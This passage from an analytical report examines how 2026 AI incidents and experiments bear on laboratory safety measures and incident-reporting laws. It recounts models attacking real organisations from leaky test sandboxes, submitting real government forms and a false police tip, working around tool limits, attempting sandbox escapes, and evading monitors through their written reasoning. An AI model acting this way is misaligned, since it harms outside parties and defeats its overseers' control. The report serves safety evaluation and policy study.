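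The wider search's incident rate can't be compared directly with the earlier one. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. This difference doesn't mean that safety improved 2,500-fold between July and September, because the larger total includes training transcripts, logs from subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, most of which probably offered far less opportunity for such an incident. A rate used to check for open connections should be based on the number of hacking tests in environments that were supposed to be sealed.

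Finding no other incidents as severe as the four known ones did not rule out milder ones, and Anthropic disclosed some of these a month later.

### The October cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers events the company considers much less serious. Anthropic sorts them into four categories by what Claude did: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools.

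The form category shows how much a description of behaviour can leave out. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three cases of it:

- an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident;
- Claude Haiku 4.5, under instructions to stop before the final submission, submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page;
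- Haiku 4.5, while inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions did not prohibit submitting forms.

An explicit ban on submissions might have prevented the false tip, but it would have done little to prevent the incident in which the model already had instructions to stop and expected another confirmation page. A laboratory testing clearer instructions would need to split this category, while one testing a sealed network could leave it whole.

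Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October behaviours to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. Persistence is close to "recklessness", the label from September, and resembles one of OpenAI's four patterns. Persistence and recklessness seem to differ mainly in whether the model's determination could cause harm. If so, a safety measure that made the consequences milder could move incidents from recklessness to persistence even if models ignored restrictions as often as before.

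In response, Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has extended a cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations. A model with no access to real websites cannot submit real forms, so if such cases disappear from Anthropic's evaluations, that will not be evidence that the training worked.

Anthropic also took a long time to find the false tip. Claude sent it on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police calling the delay unacceptable. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so a record limited to incidents that caused harm would probably leave it out.

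### Coding the July incidents with HFACS

Anthropic's labels mostly concern either the test set-up or the model. HFACS, the four-level scheme from aviation, also covers supervision and the organisation. The illustrative coding below is based on the published accounts and has separate rows for people and models. In one of those accounts, the head of Irregular, the company that ran the tests, blamed human error and time pressure.

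| Level | Finding | Likely category | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts: people | Someone left the test machines connected to the internet | None | Whether this was a lapse, a bad decision or a breach of a rule |
| Unsafe acts: models | The models attacked real organisations | Decision error | Whether any of them knowingly exceeded its task |
| Preconditions | The prompt ruled out internet access, but the machines had it | Technological environment | How the prompt and the set-up came to differ |
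| Preconditions | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | Crew resource mismanagement | Who had told whom what |
| Supervision | The companies did not verify every connection beforehand or monitor the logs live | Inadequate supervision | Who was responsible for doing so |
| Organisational influences | Staff at Irregular were under time pressure | Operational process | Where the pressure came from, and whether Anthropic shared it |

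A coder can record that people made an error but cannot categorize their unsafe acts further, because that would require knowing what the person who configured the machines was trying to do. The remedy also depends on what that person intended. A checklist could help someone who forgot a step, but not someone who believed that the exercise needed a connection.

The two upper levels have one entry each, which leaves three of the four supervision categories and two of the three organisational categories blank. These blanks have different meanings. Anthropic states that neither company knew of the open connection, so "failure to correct a known problem" can fairly safely be marked "no". Resource management and organisational climate should be marked "unknown". "Planned inappropriate operation" is debatable, because Anthropic deliberately ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, which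 is standard in such tests but risky if the isolation fails.

If coders entered "no" whenever an account didn't mention organisational causes, these causes would look rare. They would then seem to become more common once a laboratory published more thorough investigations.

Recklessness does not fit HFACS very well either. An act is a violation only if it breaks a rule, and the prompts set no limits on where the models could search. "Decision error" is therefore the best available category for all three models, even though Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was real, Mythos 5 reasoned its way out of that conclusion, and the research model stopped. Training that made models stop more often would not change the HFACS category of any attack that had already begun.

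Most of the entries are also identical for the three incidents, because the incidents have the same origin. Someone adding up the codes would count inadequate supervision three times, although there was essentially one arrangement between two companies. A few details differ. For example, only the Opus 4.7 incident involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, which Irregular could have avoided by checking its invented names against existing websites.

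METR may be able to fill some of the gaps. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. Interviews could establish who was responsible for the connection and how much time they had, which transcripts of a model's actions will not show. The initial term is eight weeks, so it would run until early November if it began around 9 September, when Anthropic announced the agreement.

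### METR's catalogue

METR also collects incidents from several companies. In June 2026, its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contained 44 incidents, in each of which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. It may not be an ideal judge, since seven of the incidents involve its own behaviour.

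Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

Like the hospital index of medication errors, these scales are better suited to evaluating oversight than prevention. If a laboratory improved its monitoring and the incidents it still missed were increasingly limited to the upper tiers, that would suggest the monitoring was catching the simpler ones. Evaluating a check on network connections would require other information, because an agent can overreach just as far inside a sealed environment.

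The catalogue could not show a trend even for oversight, though, because of the way METR assembled it:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations of companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR judged more than 100 solutions from its evaluations to be cheating and chose the 18 it found most interesting. If a new training method halved the cheating, METR could still find 18 interesting examples. The public cases depend just as much on what companies write down. Thirteen of them came from the system card for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the catalogue would have been 30% smaller if Anthropic had described that model's behaviour in less detail.

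Anthropic's July incidents are also a borderline case for such a list. Anthropic first interpreted the models as believing that they were doing what the exercise required, in which case they would not have deliberately acted against anyone's intentions. The September interpretation makes the incidents much stronger candidates, but their deception scores would still be low because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

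None of METR's 24 publicly sourced incidents came from a document by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but this is not evidence that their agents behave better. The two anonymous cases could have come from any company that took part in METR's assessment, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have since disclosed similar incidents that had happened months earlier. If laboratories were ranked by how few incidents they had published, Anthropic would be near the bottom, largely because it searched its transcripts and published what it found.

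## Is there evidence that laboratory safety measures reduce errors?

There is some evidence that safety measures reduce errors, but hardly any of it comes from counting incidents. Laboratories have learned more by running a model many times, with a safety measure in some runs and without it in others. These tests have found large effects, mostly in simulations, for several measures that act on models. There is almost no evidence on measures meant to stop staff from making mistakes.

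### Why incident counts from 2026 cannot settle it

In the weeks after the July incidents, Anthropic was adding a classifier, widening its monitoring and pausing some tests. During the same weeks it also paused its higher-risk training environments, and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand. Dividing incidents by the number of runs does not correct for this pause, because the paused runs were the ones most likely to go wrong. If a tenth of runs cause nine-tenths of incidents and a laboratory suspends only those runs, the rate per run falls by almost 90% even though no model or procedure has improved.

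OpenAI also made several changes at once. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it added new tests, changed the model's training, began monitoring whole sessions and gave users more control. If failures then became rarer, no one could tell from the count which change was responsible, or whether people were simply using the model less.

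A new monitor can also distort before-and-after comparisons, because it both prevents incidents and changes how many are counted. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppose models try to leave their sandboxes 100 times a quarter. Before the classifier is introduced, 20 attempts reach an outside system and staff notice three of them. Afterwards, the classifier blocks 90 attempts, and two of the other ten reach an outside system, both of which staff notice. Actual break-ins have fallen from 20 to 2, a rate ratio of 0.1, but a laboratory that compares recorded break-ins will calculate 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If it also logs each blocked attempt as an incident, its count will rise from 3 to 92.

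Serious incidents are also too rare for a quick comparison. Anthropic has found four that occurred in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, about a third of two-month periods would have none by chance.

### Replaying the incidents

A replay test avoids most of these problems because the researchers change one detail and keep everything else the same. For its September assessment, Anthropic cut the transcript of an incident at a chosen point, edited what the model had just read, and let the model continue from there many times. Another language model judged whether the first model still took the harmful action.

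| Model in the incident | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded its malicious package by the original route; 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of replays, against 0% without it |
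| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record for a long-established business | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, against 69% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When it was about to commit to its malicious package, these signs raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further proof made no difference, but clearly denying it permission did. For both models, stating what they were allowed to attack worked much better than adding clues about their environment.

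The reminder to Mythos 5 became less effective within a few turns. It stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in 55% when one turn separated them and 40% when three did. Anthropic's new rule requires testers to state the scope in every prompt, but a prompt comes at the start and the whole run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so the statement may lose much of its effect later in a run.

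Replaying an incident from the middle cannot test whether an instruction at the start might have kept the model from forming the harmful plan. Britain's AI Security Institute came closer to testing this when it placed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have been left connected to the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took malicious action against outside parties in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The rate ratio is 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.14. Few laboratory safety measures have an effect estimate this clear, although everything Astra attacked was simulated.

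Anthropic also tested giving its research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model had lost its assigned target when the environment shut the machine down on schedule, and had then searched for others. With the command available, it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone. When the command was offered later, after the model had reasoned about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. Such a command can also fail, as in the January incident, when an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times but a misconfiguration kept it running.

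Replaying a transcript many times still gives Anthropic evidence about only one incident. The model may also continue the harmful behaviour partly because it already appears in the unedited part of the transcript. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses.

### Newer models in similar situations

To test whether later models would behave better, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It also built ordinary software tasks that a model could finish only by probing or crossing its sandbox boundary.

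| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm about 0.4 times as often as Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 is an unusual baseline. Anthropic designed the exercise around failures like the one that drew attention to that model, so its successors would probably have scored better in any case. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm about 1.4 and 1.5 times as often as Opus 4.7, which puts them roughly back at the level of the older models.

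The sandbox results are better evidence of progress because both new models did better than all the older ones. However, the results do not show which measure helped. Anthropic suspects that removing flawed training environments was the main reason, but the models differ in many other ways.

Anthropic had other models take over the original transcripts just before the harm. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of the Mythos 5 incident but in almost no replays of the research model's incident. Mythos 5.1 declined in about 75% to 85% of replays of each of the three incidents.

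Anthropic warns against treating the simulated rates as real ones. The software running the hacking exercise was set up to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in practice. In every run with severe harm, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. If models attack only what they correctly recognise as a simulation, these percentages greatly overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems, so that possibility is only partly reassuring.

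### Would the monitors have caught them?

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Most were not designed for hacking tests, and none had been in use on these tests.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
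| Auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run | 66% of actions | 7% of actions | 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm | About 50% of actions during the attack |

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning caused the offline monitor's miss. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model only through what the model wrote. Hiding the reasoning in every case would probably have fixed the Mythos 5 miss but caused the monitor to miss the research model.

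The hacking classifiers had a perfect record, but they reacted to the instructions for the exercise itself, long before anything had gone wrong, so they would have stopped a harmless test as well. For that reason, Anthropic does not use them in these evaluations. A proper test of a monitor also includes sessions in which the model behaved well, to measure how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

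Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them in response to the incidents, so this result is unsurprising. There were also only three incidents, and a monitor that caught only 37% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three.

OpenAI has run similar tests. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI also writes that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. That would be a rate ratio below 0.01, but "can" suggests a best case, and OpenAI changed the software and the instructions at the same time. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI also replayed a small set of environments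 in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and OpenAI said the new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions.

A monitor that detects an incident prevents it only if the monitor blocks the action or somebody acts on the warning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Counting every flagged incident as prevented assumes an effective response, which OpenAI did not make after the June alert.

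### Changing how models are trained

Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed environments. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an error bar from roughly 26% to 52%. Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never carried out the attack in this simulation.

The benefit of screening Anthropic's real training environments is harder to measure. During a freeze of about a month in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. That percentage doesn't measure how much the models improved as a result. Estimating the improvement directly would require training two otherwise identical models, one on the repaired mix and one on the unrepaired mix.

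Anthropic made such a comparison for "alignment environments", training tasks designed to teach a model appropriate limits. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a second version that received more of these environments. Both started from the same point midway through training. Anthropic scored both versions for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10.

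| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Version with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the extra environments would have appeared to produce an improvement of 2.4 points. The released version also improved, so 1.3 points is the better estimate. But that estimate comes from only one training run of each kind, and results vary from run to run. The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which may account for some of the difference.

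Anthropic could have discovered this effect before release. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early alignment environments and one without. Its tests showed only a small difference, within the usual variation between runs, and employees found the version trained without the environments much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers that decision a mistake. The tests were probably too broad to detect the effect, since Anthropic was not yet tracking biased reasoning closely.

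Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI research agents devised other training methods that significantly reduced ten types of failure, including deception and sycophancy, on public benchmarks. Better benchmark scores may well mean fewer incidents, but the benchmarks alone cannot establish that.

### Behaviour rates from one model to the next

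A laboratory can also count defined behaviours in everyday use, where there are far more sessions than in any simulation. OpenAI has a monitor that reviews its employees' coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. The true rate was therefore below about 1 in 10,000 sessions, unless the monitor missed many cases.

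According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. This is encouraging, but employees mostly notice obvious misbehaviour, and OpenAI said it could not yet confidently estimate how many subtler cases the monitor missed.

The categories also change. OpenAI's Astra system card tracks 11 categories of misalignment, up from six in earlier cards, so their totals are not directly comparable. To compare the models, OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 tasks from internal use, with simulated tool responses, and applied the same monitor to both. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73, a ratio of 0.47 (95% confidence interval about 0.31 to 0.70 if the flags are independent).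 Milder flags also became less common, but Astra searched for login details more often, which the totals would not have shown.

These flags depended on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. Some of the difference between Astra and Sol may therefore come from misbehaviour the monitor missed. Missed cases would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for very destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest are usually visible without the reasoning, but it is more plausible for deception.

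A model may also behave better when it identifies a task as a possible test. In the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that test awareness doesn't explain the whole difference, but Astra may have identified some tasks as possible tests without its reasoning showing it.

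Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that such low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by Transformer.

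Both the tests and the categories change quickly. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests 19 days after publishing the card, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. It had already changed its category "undermining evaluation validity" to "oversight gaming".

At Anthropic, two measures of biased reasoning that share a name showed different trends during Opus 5's training. The average score for severe biased reasoning in the simulated scenarios fell from about 4.4 to 1.7, while the share of episodes that a classifier flagged for a milder form stayed between 2.5% and 2.7%. Anthropic does not know how closely the two forms are related. Scores for the severe form have generally declined across models, though not steadily. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, the later Mythos 5 about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than 2.

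### The same models with and without a rule

OpenAI's most useful comparison for judging a single measure is a test of four models in simulated workplaces, with and without a confirmation policy. The policy tells an agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

| Model | All unwanted outcomes: without → with | Ratio | Unauthorised transactions: without → with | Ratio |
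|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% → 7.2% | 0.37 | 33.5% → 5.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% → 5.7% | 0.42 | 24.6% → 4.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% → 8.0% | 0.43 | 38.0% → 7.4% | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% → 3.0% | 0.88 | 6.8% → 4.3% | 0.63 |

The results also show how counting all unwanted outcomes together can dilute a policy's measured effect. The policy requires approval for purchases, among other actions, so unauthorised transactions are close to its target category. For Sol, these transactions fell by about 80%, while all unwanted outcomes together fell by less than 60%.

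The policy also had much less effect on Astra, which rarely misbehaved in these tests even without it. Someone who tested it only on Astra might decide that it was hardly worth having, while results from Sol alone would lead people to expect too much from it on the next model. A safety measure's effect depends on the model, and laboratories replace their models every few months.

### Measures against human and organisational error

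A confirmation policy restrains the model. Laboratories have also introduced measures to correct mistakes by the people who set up tests, write instructions or respond to warnings, but there is much less evidence about these measures.

| Measure | Mistake it addresses | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed | An open connection | No estimate |
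| Confirming that a task can be solved | A task that tempts the model to look elsewhere | Indirect: the research model gave up when Anthropic offered it an exit |
| Stating the scope explicitly | Vague instructions | Harmful runs fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500 in a simulation |
| Rewriting instructions that encourage workarounds | A badly worded prompt | OpenAI saw the behaviour less often, but gave no figure |
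| Reviewing training environments by hand | A flawed environment | No estimate |
| Alerting staff within 30 minutes and pausing work if nobody resolves the problem | An ignored warning | No estimate |

The estimate for explicit scope covers only what happens after someone has written the instruction. It does not measure how often a busy tester would forget to write it, or whether a checklist would help. Much of this gap in the evidence probably exists because laboratories can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point but cannot do this with an engineer.

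Verifying sandboxes is very likely to help, but how much depends partly on how often people set them up wrongly. Such errors apparently happen at Anthropic as well as at its outside partners. After the July incidents, Anthropic scanned recent evaluations in its own sandbox system and found various misconfigurations that models had made use of, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden external resources.

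Human review can fail even when automated checks work. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers should uphold more warnings as a result, so the share of environments recorded as flawed may rise even if the environments are no worse.

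## Do incident reporting laws produce data fit for evaluation?

A law can require every developer to report the same kinds of event to the same office within the same number of days, which voluntary disclosures have not achieved. But legislators wrote the laws that exist at the end of 2026 mainly to alert officials to severe harm. Most incidents that a laboratory would use to judge a safety measure fall below these laws' reporting thresholds.

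### What each regime covers

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Both articles concern "serious incidents". According to Sidhu and colleagues, the harms that qualify are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 sets no fixed deadline, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for the models it covers does, and the code's deadlines also apply to serious cybersecurity breaches.

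California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage;
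- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

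The US federal government has no comparable law, but it took several steps in October 2026 after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted real visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's website in May and August, and that the department processed none of them. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as the task force's first "action".

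The task force called disclosure a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays earlier reports, notes that nobody had specified how the government would check compliance or punish violations. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process. He was still working on national standards on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

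On 16 October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A "control near-miss" is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

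| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Analysis of causes | Who receives it | Public totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The four serious harms | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The provider must investigate | National authorities | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, with 5 for breaches | Root-cause analysis, under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
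| California, SB 53 | The four critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Only a short description of the event | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | Only a short description of the event | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Annual reports planned |
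| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents involving a developer's models, not yet defined further | Immediately | Not specified | Federal officials, through a process still in development | None so far |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | Root-cause analysis and an after-action report | NIST and the NSA, if the developer chooses | None so far |

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

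SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called this a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

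The law's wording explains the officials' conclusion. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. Only the fourth, which does not require harm, could plausibly have applied. But someone would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, not just that they got past its controls, and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York uses the same definition, so the breach would presumably fall below its threshold too.

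OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. The breach does not obviously match any of the Act's four harms, but it fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well. It also meets the federal definition of a control incident, which applies whether or not an outside party is affected.

One of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 would therefore be counted in the EU but not in California. Even the EU's record would be incomplete. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that OpenAI's wiki incident in May fell below the AI Act's threshold. If OpenAI introduced a measure to prevent unauthorised communication between agents, both incidents would be of the kind it was meant to prevent, but the EU would have a record of only one.

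### Near misses

High reporting thresholds leave very few incidents to compare. Suppose California receives two reports in 2027 and none in 2028. Even if the risk of an incident were the same in both years, two independent incidents would both fall in 2027 a quarter of the time.

Counting near misses could make the numbers large enough. If a laboratory had three break-ins a year through open connections, and 20 near misses of the same kind for each, it would have about 60 near misses a year, more than the 49 it needs beforehand to detect a halving. Near misses would also help in judging monitors, because a monitor that blocks an escape that would otherwise have succeeded turns an incident into a near miss. A record that includes both can show this change.

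Of the regimes in the table, only the voluntary federal practices treat near misses as a separate class of event to share. SB 53's deception category covers some events that harmed nobody, but only if they show an increased risk of catastrophe.

The federal definition still leaves much to the judgment of the person applying it. If a laboratory discovers that 500 test runs had an open connection and no model used it, it could report 500 near misses, one, or none if it reasons that the models were unlikely to try. Counting near misses therefore requires a rule based on checkable facts, such as "the environment was connected and the model sent at least one request outside it".

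### Exposure

None of these regimes requires developers to report how many runs or agent hours their incidents came from. A regulator that received four reports one year and six the next could not tell whether safety had deteriorated or laboratories had run more tests. Even a rough measure of activity, such as the hours worked that oil refineries use, would be much better than none.

Separate reporting systems could make the right denominator easier to find. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs three, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. AI regulators could similarly use separate systems for training, evaluation and everyday use. Each activity would then have its own unit of exposure, and sudden growth in one would not obscure changes in another.

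Auditors might supply some of the missing figures. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether they are keeping to the accord. An auditor with access to a laboratory's logs could count the runs and search a sample for incidents that staff missed, but the companies have not promised to publish such figures.

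### Causes

The legal categories in Europe and California describe outcomes and dangers, so they cannot be used to identify a target category. If one agent disrupts a hospital's computer network after a tester leaves a connection open, and another does so after a user tells it to, both incidents are disruptions of critical infrastructure under the AI Act. A check on test environments could have prevented only the first.

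The best information on causes is probably in the reports that companies file under the EU code, which include a root-cause analysis. If these analyses are detailed enough, EU officials could use them to assign each incident to much finer categories. Outsiders could not, because the EU does not require the reports to be published. GovAI points out that the EU also does not require independent investigations or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

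The federal practices call for more evidence than the state laws do. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, developers should preserve model weights, logs, reasoning and tool calls that the system rejected, and have people verify the key facts. Before restarting, they should show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example with a small test that replays what the agent did.

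The practices also list technical controls that could serve as a coding scheme. These include restricting network access, stating the scope of each task and limiting communication between agents. If every report recorded which of these controls was missing or failed, an analyst could find all the incidents that involved an open connection, or all those that involved unclear instructions. Developers would need to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each control, and the document does not include a form for this.

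The federal definition excludes some incidents because of their cause. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as a control incident. This usefully separates attacks from spontaneous misbehaviour. But a developer could not use control incidents to measure the effect of a filter against hidden instructions, because the definition excludes all the incidents the filter is meant to prevent.

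The way NIST divides its guidance may add a further complication. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The Hugging Face attack would belong in both. Unless reports filed under the two parts share an identifier, an analyst could miss the evidence filed under one of them or count the attack twice. Participants at a NIST workshop in May asked for common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

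### When the clock starts

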